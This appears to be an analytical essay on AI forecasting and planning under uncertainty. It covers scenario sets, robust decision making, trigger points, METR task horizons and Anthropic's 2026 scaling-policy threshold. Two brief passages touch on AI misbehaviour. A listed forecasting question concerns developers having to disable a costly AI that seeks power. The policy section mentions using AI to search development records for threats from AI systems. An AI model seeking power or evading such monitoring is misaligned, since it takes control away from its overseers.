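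The price of oil roughly quadrupled between October 1973 and January 1974. Shell's planners had correctly predicted the rise and its underlying cause, but they expected it closer to 1975, when the exporters' price agreement with the oil companies was about to run out. They didn't foresee the October 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours or the Arab embargo that followed. Wack estimated that no more than about a third of Shell's important decision centers had acted on the scenarios.

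The most famous success of scenario planning therefore came from something close to a forecast. Wack's team argued that cheap oil could hardly last, rather than presenting cheap and expensive oil as equally plausible. It had a good causal reason, as did the nuclear experts who could see which countries were close to a bomb. Like Kokotajlo's 2021 story, Wack's scenarios may be famous mainly because they turned out well.

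### Building a set, step by step

Peter Schwartz, who later ran scenario planning at Shell, popularized a procedure that many organizations still use. Suppose a health ministry applies it to AI in 2035. (The details are invented.)

The ministry starts with a focal decision, in this case how many doctors should begin training as radiologists in 2027, because without one almost anything about AI in medicine could seem relevant. It then lists the driving forces that could affect the decision, such as the accuracy of AI at reading scans, the law on medical liability, the number of elderly patients and the price of computing power.

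Some of these forces are fixed elements, like Wack's rain in the hills. Everyone who will be over 65 in 2035 is already alive, so the ministry can estimate the number of elderly patients fairly well. The planners build the fixed elements into every scenario. They rank the other forces by importance to the decision and by uncertainty, and call those that rank high on both the critical uncertainties. The top two become the axes of a grid. Here they are whether AI can read most scans without a doctor's help, and whether the law lets a hospital act on the AI's reading alone. The planners write a story for each combination of outcomes.

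| | The law requires a doctor | The law lets AI decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI can read most scans unaided** | Doctors sign reports they rarely change. The ministry still needs many of them, and the job becomes dull. | Hospitals need a few specialists for hard cases. Many of those who began training in 2027 have to change careers. |
| **AI still needs help** | Scans pile up because there are too few radiologists. | Hospitals cut staff too early, miss cancers and struggle to rehire. |

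The exercise is useful because a ministry that had only asked how good AI would be might have missed the top-left story, in which very good AI saves few jobs. But the grid varies only two of the five uncertainties, which have 32 combinations if each has two outcomes. Planners have to fit other possibilities, such as the AI supplier doubling its prices or a hostile state disabling its data centers, into one of the four stories or ignore them.

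The axes may also depend on each other. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI can read most scans unaided by 2035. If it can, there is an 80% chance that legislators let it decide alone, and if it can't, the chance is only 5%. The four stories then have very unequal chances, even though the grid shows them as boxes of the same size. The story with early staff cuts has a 2% chance (0.4 × 0.05), and the one with few specialists has a 48% chance (0.6 × 0.8).

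Sorting futures into boxes also hides when changes happen. A future in which AI learns to read scans in 2028 goes in the same box as one in which it learns in 2034, but radiologists who began training in 2027 may never finish in the first and will have had some years of work in the second.

Published sets of AI scenarios often have two axes. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) describes four futures for 2030, which differ in how far AI advances and how ready workers are for it. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also chose two variables: whether AI research by AI drives rapid growth in capability, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. It wrote five scenarios, each with two endings. Branching endings restore some of the timing and choice that a grid removes, but the reader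 has to keep ten futures in mind.

### Scenarios of a future to aim for

All of these sets are exploratory, meaning they describe what could happen. A normative scenario instead describes what its writers think should happen and how to get there. The Government Office for Science recommends backcasting, or working back from a desired future to the steps needed today, as one of three uses for its AI scenarios.

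The best-known normative scenario for AI is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the group behind *AI 2027*. The group calls its story Plan A, "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. According to a summary of the 90-page document on Timewell, a Japanese company's website, the delay depends on a deal between the two countries and a system for verifying that both keep to it.

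The document also sketches four alternatives. In Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI projects. In Plan C, it gives up part of its lead to spend more time on safety. In Plan D, it races at full speed, and in Plan S, development stops indefinitely. These resemble an exploratory set of scenarios, except that they describe strategies a government could choose rather than conditions it might face.

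The economics newsletter Faster, Please! has objected that a scenario with one plainly absurd key premise deserves no more trust than a witness caught lying, whose entire testimony a jury may disregard. The newsletter would treat *AI 2040* in roughly the same way. The premise most open to doubt is that two rivals would agree to hold back a technology that each sees as decisive, and would let each other check that they were complying.

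The AI Futures Project states its premise openly and doesn't claim that it will come true, so the comparison with a lying witness is unfair. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Astral Codex Ten calls the plan a "wish list". Rodriguez and Cox (2026) likewise present it as a proposal in their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, and the interview also discusses more likely alternatives. An unlikely plan can be worth pursuing. If campaigning raised the chance of a deal from 2% to 4%, a deal would still be unlikely, but the extra two percentage points could be very valuable.

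A weaker version of the objection holds. Most of the story takes place after the deal, so if there is no deal, its account of the 2030s is of little use to a government. The recommendation also contains an ordinary forecast, that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. By November the authors thought that, without a substantial slowdown, a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. That would leave governments less time to negotiate than the plan seems to assume.

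### How the UK and the OECD chose their ranges

Exploratory sets have no desired ending, so their writers need another way to choose which futures to include. The UK government has produced two such sets. It wrote the first in 2023 for an international summit on AI safety and published it in 2025, then released the second in June 2026. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published its own set between those two releases.

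| | UK, written in 2023 | OECD, February 2026 | UK, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Five uncertainties | Mainly the speed of AI progress | Six uncertainties |
| Number of scenarios | Five | Four, with eight variants | Five |
| Least capable AI in 2030 | Better than in the early 2020s, but disappointing | About the level of 2025 | Substantially better than in 2026 |
| Most capable AI in 2030 | So general that nobody can test all its uses | Equal to people or better in all cognitive abilities | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
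| Probabilities | None | None | None |

For the first UK set, officials and experts chose two extreme but plausible outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. They compared every outcome with every other and discarded combinations that made no sense, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. This method covers more uncertainties than a two-axis grid, but the final choice still depends on what the experts judged useful.

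The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) deliberately includes no largely benign future, because it assumes no new UK policy and most of the experts consulted thought such a future would require it. Anyone who took its five scenarios as a fair sample of possible futures would have become too pessimistic. The 2026 set adds a happier scenario, "Augmented Growth", in which AI automates most remote work but people stay involved and the economy booms. The office added it for balance, so its inclusion isn't evidence that the outlook has improved.

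The second set scores each of its six uncertainties from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations, and again describes five. None of the five has very capable AI that few people use. The office generally assumes that better AI will mean wider use, though it concedes that law, culture or limited access could prevent this. Its remedy for such gaps is to test plans against separate shocks as well, including a failed policy, a trend that stops and an unexpected event.

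Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) took a simpler approach in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD. Their four scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves. They drew on published research and interviews with nine experts, then used METR's task horizon to make the scenarios concrete. The table gives the length of software task that AI completes half the time.

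| Scenario | Assumption | Task length in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | The length doubles every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month |

A day here means 24 hours, so "24 days" is 576 hours of work, or more than three months for someone with a full-time job. The gap between the scenarios also depends on assumptions that Hobbs and colleagues admit are partly arbitrary. The level in "Progress Accelerates" would arrive in 2027 instead of 2030 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, and in 2034 if each took 3% less.

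The eight variants allow for AI improving unevenly, which a single speed of progress leaves out. In "Forgetful AI", progress continues but systems still can't retain what they learn on the job. In "Digital-Only AI", systems are excellent at computer work but poor at anything physical. The OECD set has much less detail than the British ones on who will control AI or how many people will use it.

The OECD scenarios also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence on advanced AI by a large international group of researchers. A note on the page for the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* describes this contribution as "empirical foresight". The safety report similarly treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as all plausible by 2030.

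That agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the three documents share people as well as sources and could easily contain the same oversights. The safety report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was one of the nine experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed, and the report's writing team commented on their work. Hobbs also advised on the second UK set.

### When events overtake the lowest scenario

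"Progress Stalls" was out of date almost immediately. The OECD published it on February 3, 2026, using evidence up to the previous October. The scenario's four-hour limit for 2030 came from doubling METR's estimate of 137 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, the best system at the time. The Government Office for Science cites a METR estimate of 12 hours for February 2026, three times that limit.

Part of this jump comes from a change in measurement. In January, METR adopted a new set of tasks, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 to 214 minutes. Doubling that gives a limit of about seven hours, and the 12-hour estimate was uncertain enough that the true figure could have been as low as five hours. But by May, METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau at 2025 levels.

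For a while, progress was also faster than in the OECD's faster scenarios. The increase from 214 minutes to 12 hours took six months and amounts to about 1.75 doublings, while "Progress Accelerates" includes less than one doubling in its first six months. This comparison rests on two uncertain measurements, but it suggests that near-term progress could exceed even the fastest scenario in the set.

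Events have ruled out the number, and with it the picture of AI in 2030 as a more polished version of AI in 2025, but they haven't ruled out a plateau. Hobbs and colleagues say that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop improving. Someone planning for a stall should now imagine one at a much higher level of capability, and a ministry that had prepared for "Progress Stalls" as its slow case would have to redo its plans.

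The British sets show a similar shift. The 2023 set had a scenario called "AI Disappoints". In its successor, "Slow Burn", AI writes nearly all code by 2030. The office explains that AI is now unlikely to disappoint conclusively. The office also cut another scenario's capability score from 3 to 1, because what had looked like moderate progress in 2023 now looked like a slowdown. "Slow Burn" could also date quickly, since its AI is still poor at producing new insights in 2030, and by October 2026 AI had reportedly solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. But AI in the scenario also outperforms experts where a computer can check the answer, so it is debatable whether the mathematics results count against it.

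Collecting more data can sometimes reduce uncertainty of this kind. A few months of data were enough to rule out the low end of one published range, so the Government Office for Science goes too far when it writes that more data cannot resolve it.

### Should each scenario have a probability?

None of these sets gives probabilities for its scenarios, and climate scientists have argued about whether that is wise. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and declined to say which were more likely. A year later it used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 degrees Celsius. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* to the lack of probabilities. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped lead the work on the scenarios, replied there two months later.

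Schneider started from the premise that policymakers have to weigh the cost of acting against the chance of harm, so a range without probabilities is of limited use to them. For example, someone who spreads probability evenly across the warming range of 1.4 to 5.8 degrees gets an 18% chance of more than 5 degrees. Someone who thinks 2.5 degrees most likely, with the probability falling in a straight line to zero at each end of the range, gets about 4%. These two people could reasonably disagree about how much to spend on sea walls. Defenders of scenarios can answer that policymakers don't need probabilities for decisions that look good under every scenario, but they still need them for the many decisions that look good under only some.

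He next argued that if experts won't give probabilities, readers will make up their own. Readers have since done so. In July 2001 the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% range for warming. Some later readers treated the highest of a newer set of climate scenarios as the expected future. In Britain, the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 AI scenarios and kept only the three with advanced AI, because it took high capability as given, which gave the two slow scenarios a probability of zero for that exercise.

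Giving every scenario equal weight makes the probability of an outcome depend on how many scenarios of each kind the writers happened to include. Two of the five scenarios in the first UK set had the top score for capability, so equal weights would give such AI a 40% chance. The writers later merged those two, so equal weights give it only a 20% chance in the 2026 set, even though AI had improved enormously in the meantime.

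Schneider's remaining premise was that experts' probabilities, however subjective, would be better than everyone else's. For AI, this is the weakest part of his argument, because experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament underestimated AI progress, although the superforecasters did worse. But his argument requires only that experts do better than a policymaker guessing alone.

Grübler and Nakicenovic replied that probability in the natural sciences rests on repeated measurements, while the coming century will happen only once and depends on human choices. But people can also assign probabilities to single events, and we can score many such forecasts together. The spread of nuclear weapons happens only once, yet in the study by Tetlock and colleagues, experts' forecasts of it were informative 25 years ahead.

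Human choice is a more serious difficulty. A government that reads about a dangerous scenario may act to prevent it, so to give the scenario a probability, the writers would have to guess how persuasive it will be. They can avoid this with conditional forecasts, such as a 30% chance of a takeoff by 2030 if governments do nothing new. The UK scenarios already assume that the UK government does nothing new, so they would suit such a forecast quite well.

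The two also worried that invented numbers would hide how little anyone knows, and that nobody can work out the joint probability of a scenario's many linked assumptions, such as those about population, technology and growth. They are right about whole scenarios. A detailed scenario has almost no chance of coming true exactly, and the UK scenarios overlap, so their probabilities needn't add up to 100%.

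Forecasters can more easily give probabilities for a measurable outcome. They could divide the task horizon at the end of 2030 into three ranges (less than a week, a week to three months, and longer) and say how likely each is. The horizon will fall in exactly one of them. Scenario writers could then use the stories to explain how each outcome might come about and what it would be like, without claiming that the details are likely.

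The official writers have not entirely avoided probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues report that the experts they interviewed expected AI in 2030 to be at about the level of "Progress Slows" or "Progress Continues", though all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. The Government Office for Science excludes likelihoods but lists among its findings that AI capabilities "will continue to increase". That finding is a forecast with a probability near 100%, and it contradicts the OECD's judgement four months earlier that a plateau was plausible.

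### Do scenario exercises improve judgement?

The main psychological argument for scenarios is that people are too sure of themselves. Most people give much too narrow a range when asked for one that they are 90% certain contains some unknown figure. In experiments published in 1993, the management scholar Paul Schoemaker found that working through scenarios led business students to widen their ranges. This is probably an improvement for people who start out overconfident, but a wider range isn't automatically better, since someone could avoid ever being wrong by making every range absurdly wide.

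Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) tested another bias, people's tendency to choose differently depending on whether a description emphasizes gains or losses. Business students who had done a scenario exercise were less prone to it.

A 2015 study by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues is more informative than experiments on students, who have little at stake and little experience. The researchers asked transport professionals to judge long-range investments before and after using scenarios. The professionals tended to rate an investment higher after studying a scenario in which it would be useful, and lower after studying one in which it wouldn't. Using multiple scenarios did not reliably make them less confident, but it did lead them to favor more flexible investments.

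Advocates of the method would hope for this flexibility. The other result is more awkward, because reading a story doesn't make it more likely to happen. If one vivid scenario can change a professional's view of a road or a port, a minister who remembers only "Take-Off" from the five UK scenarios may end up with worse judgement than before. Reading the whole set would help if the set is balanced, but the first UK set was not meant to be.

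The evidence that scenarios improve results is even weaker. Researchers can compare companies that use scenarios with companies that don't, but well-run companies may be more likely to use them.

The most worrying experiments are in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked specialists for the probabilities of different futures for Canada and Japan, including whether Quebec would secede. They then imagined in detail how each future could come about and gave their probabilities again. Many of the probabilities rose, even for mutually exclusive futures, so the totals came to well over 1. The effect was strongest among "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory. Foxes were otherwise the better forecasters, but they could find something believable in almost every story.

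Suppose that an official does the same for AI progress up to 2030 (the figures are invented).

| Outcome | Before the exercise | After it | Scaled back to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows or stops | 30% | 45% | 30% |
| Progress continues | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Progress accelerates | 20% | 45% | 30% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **150%** | **100%** |

Dividing every probability by 1.5 makes the total correct again, but the chance of acceleration has still risen by half. As with the forecasters who were asked about Poland, the increase is justified if the story corrected an oversight, but not if the story was only easy to picture. An organization that wants both scenarios and probabilities should therefore record the probabilities before anyone reads the stories, and ask for a reason for any later change.

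## Making decisions when the probabilities are disputed

Probabilities for slow, steady and fast AI progress help a government choose a policy only if the people deciding accept them, and for AI in the 2030s they often don't. Decision researchers use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where the parties cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. With AI, people disagree on all three. Forecasters disagree about how strongly AI will speed up AI research, their date ranges for an automated coder differ by decades, and some people would welcome a fully automated economy that others would hate.

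The standard method is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and pick the policy with the best total. Under deep uncertainty, people can instead look for a robust choice, one that does acceptably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures.

### RAND's method

Lempert and Popper trace robust decision making to RAND in the early 1990s. They were working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to markets, while their colleague Steve Bankes was asking how planners could use imperfect computer models of future wars. In their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes asked which actions today would serve our long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring.

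A health ministry deciding how many radiologists to train can list its options, its goals and its uncertainties, such as when AI will be able to read scans unaided, and build a computer model that connects them. The model calculates how each option would turn out under thousands of combinations of the uncertain quantities. Slides published by IIASA (2015), a research institute near Vienna, describe this as mapping assumptions onto consequences without favoring any one set.

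Software then searches the bad results for what they have in common. It might find that training 300 radiologists a year goes badly mainly when AI can read scans before 2031 and the law lets hospitals act on its reading alone. The ministry changes the plan, perhaps by making it easier for trainees to switch specialty, and runs everything again. The scenarios come from the plan's own failures, so they are bound to matter to the decision, whereas scenario planners usually write their stories first and test plans against them. The ministry doesn't have to think about probability until the end, and then it only has to judge whether the conditions that ruin the plan are likely enough to justify paying for a different one.

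The method is limited by the quality of the model. If the model leaves out AI speeding up its own research, none of the ten thousand runs will account for it.

### Three futures and three policies

Suppose a government is deciding how much to spend on an agency to test advanced AI and respond to an emergency. It can wait. It can fund a small team now and pass a law that releases more money and powers if AI reaches a stated level (the "staged" policy). Or it can build the full agency at once. The table gives invented figures for the total cost of each policy in billions of dollars, including any damage that AI causes.

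The numbers in brackets are regrets. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future.

| Policy | Progress stalls | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 10 (2) | 100 (80) | 80 |
| Staged | 5 (5) | 8 (0) | 40 (20) | **20** |
| Full agency now | 30 (30) | 25 (17) | 20 (0) | 30 |

The least-regret rule uses no probabilities and picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is the staged one. Suppose the government has two advisers, a doubter who gives the three futures probabilities of 70%, 28% and 2%, and a worrier who gives them 10%, 30% and 60%.

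| Policy | Expected cost, doubter | Expected cost, worrier |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | **4.8** | 63.0 |
| Staged | 6.5 | 26.9 |
| Full agency now | 28.4 | **22.5** |

To minimize expected costs, the doubter would wait and the worrier would build the full agency. The staged policy is the second choice for both. The doubter expects it to cost only 1.7 more than waiting, and the worrier expects it to cost 4.4 more than the full agency. If the other adviser's first choice were adopted instead, the expected cost would rise by 23.6 for the doubter and 40.5 for the worrier. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that methods of this kind can repair broken conversations between experts, officials and the public. He advocates these methods, but the example shows how this could happen, since the advisers can agree on a policy while still disagreeing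 about AI.

### Do the scenarios smuggle in probabilities?

One objection is that the least-regret rule only hides the probabilities in the choice of which futures to include. If the government leaves the third future out of the table, the largest regrets become 2, 5 and 30, and the rule favors waiting. Leaving a future out has much the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, and including a far-fetched one can make the policy depend on a one-in-a-million disaster.

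The rule's choice also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose the list also included a ban on advanced AI that costs 60 if progress would have stalled or continued, and nothing if it would have accelerated. The lowest available cost under acceleration would fall from 20 to zero, raising the staged policy's largest regret to 40. The full agency's largest regret would stay at 30, so the rule would now pick the agency. The rule would reject the ban, whose largest regret is 60, but including it would still have changed the choice among the other policies.

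I think this objection rules out using the rule to choose automatically, but it is less serious for the RAND method, which can leave the probabilities until the end. In the original table, the staged policy has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of acceleration is between about 2% and 51%, if the remaining probability is split evenly between the other two futures. Most people could say whether their own estimate falls inside that range, even if they couldn't defend 15% over 25%. Someone still has to choose the futures and estimate the costs, but everyone can see those choices and argue about them.

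Another objection is that robust choices cost too much in the likeliest case. If the doubter is right, the staged policy wastes 1.7 billion on average, and a government that hedged this way against twenty unrelated dangers would waste about 35 billion. The least-regret rule sets no limit on the number of dangers to hedge against. The best reply is to treat the extra cost as an insurance premium and compare it with the damage it prevents, though this again requires a rough probability. Another reply is to look for policies that cost little at first.

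Sometimes no available policy is robust. thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, and also bad if it relies on the crucial events coming in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. He hasn't seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it arrived that soon, and concludes that people need more time. If every policy under consideration leads to disaster in at least one scenario, the government needs a new one.

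### Plans with trigger points

Robust policies are often ones that can change. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy with a safety valve, which ensures that emissions fall but stops the cuts from becoming too expensive.

Adaptive pathways extend the idea to a sequence of decisions. Planners map which actions could follow which, estimate when each would stop being good enough, and choose trigger points for switching to the next. Britain's Environment Agency plans London's flood defenses this way. It monitors the sea level and other indicators, and can bring forward or put off the decision about replacing the Thames Barrier. As an invented example, suppose the present barrier can cope with another 50 centimeters of sea-level rise, a new one takes 15 years to build, and the sea rises by a centimeter a year. Work then has to start by the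 time the sea has risen 35 centimeters.

A plan like this needs forecasts only as far ahead as the response takes to carry out, which here is 15 years instead of a century. For AI, that could mean forecasting over a range where forecasters have some track record. *Improving judgments of existential risk* argues that even modest gains in forecasting, limited to planning one to five years ahead, would save an enormous number of lives in expectation.

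But AI capabilities grow exponentially, which makes a slow response much riskier. If a capability doubles every four months and the response takes a year to take effect, the capability will by then be eight times what it was when the trigger went off. The next table shows the growth for other doubling times, including METR's estimates of 207 days (about seven months) and 89 days for the task horizon.

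| Doubling time | Response takes 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | ×1.8 | ×3.3 | ×11 |
| 4 months | ×2.8 | ×8 | ×64 |
| 89 days | ×4.1 | ×17 | ×290 |

Suppose a government wants safeguards in place before AI can do tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. If the task horizon doubles every four months and the safeguards take a year to put in place, the government has to act when the horizon reaches 21 hours. That is beyond the 16 hours at which METR's original tasks stop giving reliable measurements. If the safeguards take two years, it has to act at 2.6 hours, which GPT-5 had already passed in August 2025 by METR's current estimate.

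Officials also need time to notice and decide. If measurement takes three months and debate takes two, a one-year response would stretch to 17 months, and the growth over that time to a factor of 19. Setting the trigger earlier allows for this but produces more false alarms, since AI might stall well before it becomes dangerous. Officials can avoid this tradeoff by doing the slow, cheap parts of the response, such as drafting the law and hiring the staff, before the trigger. If these take nine of the twelve months, the remaining three would allow less than one doubling.

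### Short-range questions about long-range scenarios

Trigger points need signposts, which are observable events or measurements chosen in advance to show which scenario is coming about. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Scoblic and Tetlock proposed getting signposts from forecasters. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) quotes their view that scenarios are often "too panoramic" to be useful, while forecasting has the opposite fault. They suggest writing several scenarios, then asking forecasters a cluster of short-range questions whose answers would together show which one is emerging.

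Each question has to pass the clairvoyance test (Treasurers Roundtable slides, 2021), meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I fall in love?" fails, so it would have to become something like "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?"

A forecasting question is more useful when the chance of a "yes" varies more between scenarios. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that AI progress stalls, a 50% chance that it continues and a 20% chance that it accelerates. The official thinks the chance that AI will complete half of month-long software tasks by the end of 2027 is 5% if progress stalls, 40% if it continues and 90% if it accelerates. Whether AI companies' revenue will double is a less useful question, because the chances are closer together, at 60%, 80% and 90%.

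| | Stalls | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| After "yes" on month-long tasks | 4% | 51% | 46% |
| After "no" on month-long tasks | 47% | 50% | 3% |
| After "yes" on revenue | 24% | 53% | 24% |

The answer to the first question changes the chance of acceleration a lot either way, while a "yes" to the second barely changes it. Forecasts are also useful before the answer is known. These figures imply a 40% chance of a "yes" on month-long tasks, so if good forecasters raised their estimate to 70% in the spring of 2027, the official would have several months' warning. A cluster has to contain different kinds of question, though, because five benchmarks that rise together are closer to one signpost than to five.

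### Conditional trees and the value of a question

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure how useful a forecasting question is. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), interviewers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters to name events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction (defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving) by 2100. The team turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight forecasters, whom the paper counts as superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of the extinction risk.

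A question's value of information is how much its answer would change someone's belief in expectation, so an alarming event counts for little if it almost certainly won't happen. The institute reports this as a percentage of the most that any question could provide. A simplified version uses $p(1-p)$, the measure of uncertainty from the test of revisions. If an event has probability $c$, and the chance of extinction is $a$ if it happens and $b$ if it doesn't, with an overall chance of $p$, the answer removes this share of the uncertainty on average:

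$$\frac{c(1-c)(a-b)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

Suppose someone puts the probability of extinction at 5%, and an event with a 10% chance of happening would raise their estimate to 20%. Learning whether that event happens would remove about 5% of their uncertainty on average. If the event instead had a 0.1% chance of happening and would raise the estimate to 50%, learning whether it happens would remove only 0.4%.

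The next table lists the five highest-scoring questions from the interviews and, for comparison, the two highest-scoring of ten popular questions from forecasting websites.

| Question | Where it came from | Average value, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel or other basics | Interviews | 3.55% |
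| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable a costly AI that seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | Interviews | 1.37% |
| Success in aligning superhuman AI | Forecasting website | 0.28% |
| A long-running bet on whether AI will pass a Turing test | Forecasting website | 0.27% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) now lets anyone forecast four of the best questions.

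The numbers are tentative. They come from eight people who were relatively sceptical about AI risk and often gave snap judgements, and nobody can yet check whether they would change their minds as much as they predicted. Other people also value different questions. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the people most worried about AI mostly wanted to know about progress in alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, while sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. A government that wants both groups to accept a trigger needs signposts that would change minds in each group.

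The top question also shows that an informative signpost can be useless as a trigger. Forecasters would learn a lot about the risk of extinction from large-scale deaths, but officials who waited for them before acting would already have failed. Officials should prefer a weaker sign that appears early enough for them to respond.

### Anthropic crosses its own line

Several AI companies have made if-then commitments in their safety policies, promising to add specified safeguards if a model reaches a specified level of capability. Anthropic published its first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

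In February 2026 the company loosened it. Announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished, as the doubling rate would imply. Anthropic also thought that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and has replaced some hard commitments with public goals that it grades itself on.

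TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* objects that the promise to pause was the only part of the policy that bound the company. It cites Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". TechTrenches accepts that reasoning and finds it worrying, because a pause hurts a company most when its rivals are close behind, so that is when the company will most want to drop the promise.

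Flexible plans are also worth much less if governments can ignore their own triggers. If a government ignores its trigger with probability $q$, and the outcome is then as bad as waiting, the staged policy's expected cost under acceleration is $40 + 60q$. Once $q$ passes one in six, the policy's expected regret under acceleration exceeds 30, and the full agency becomes the least-regret choice.

The first serious test of the new policy came in November. One of its thresholds is two years of AI progress in one year, with AI itself plausibly causing a substantial part of the doubling. The original wording could also have meant a doubling of researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that the threshold refers to the overall progress of AI capabilities. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less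 than a factor of two. METR calculated that the figures in the unredacted version implied a factor of 1.97. On November 2 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. On November 10 it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

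These statements are compatible, because the policy applies when the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling. Allowing for expectations is the best thing about the threshold, because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, and Anthropic has admitted that it identified a past acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders can't check an expectation. As Zinner points out, the filing doesn't name the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects, and METR had to leave Anthropic's forecasts out of its own report.

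The policy's planned response is weaker than the threshold that triggers it. The policy includes plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to search those records for threats from staff or AI systems, but in the November 10 filing Anthropic says only that it is "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report with new security and safety measures within weeks. With a four-month doubling time, a quarter of a doubling passes during each month of evaluation.

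A threshold of exactly two was also a poor choice for something so hard to measure. METR would not have been surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3, so arguing over 1.97 was pointless. A better rule would be to act once the probability of having crossed the threshold reaches a stated level. If acting too late is nine times as bad as a false alarm, that level is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to act well before November.

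### What war games are good for

War games can test whether a response would work before anyone needs it. Participants play governments, companies and sometimes AI systems, and respond to a developing crisis. Herman Kahn thought that scenarios could give people "ersatz experience" of situations with no precedent. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped run crisis games during the Cold War, remarked that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. A game goes further than a written scenario because the other players do things that no single author would have written.

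The share of games about AI that end in an uncontrolled race is a poor estimate of how likely such a race is, because the games are not a random sample of possible futures. The designers choose the opening crisis, the same people often play more than once, and players take risks that a real president might not, since nobody dies if they are wrong. A different briefing could also change the share without changing the real likelihood. Even if the games were a random sample and 15 out of 25 ended in a race, the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

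Measuring how long the players take to respond is more useful. If a team playing the government needs a law that nobody has drafted, or spends the first three simulated months arguing about whether AI has crossed the threshold, the real response will probably take longer than planned, so the trigger is set too late.

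## How to state uncertainty about outcomes more than a decade away

A plan with trigger points needs forecasts only a few years ahead, but some decisions can't wait for a trigger. A government setting the pension age, or a student choosing a medical specialty, needs some view of the 2040s now. Nobody has a scored record of forecasting AI that far ahead, so forecasters need to state their numbers in a way that shows readers how little to rely on them. This is hard, and in some of the best-known misreadings the forecasters had been fairly open about their doubts.

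### A year in a title

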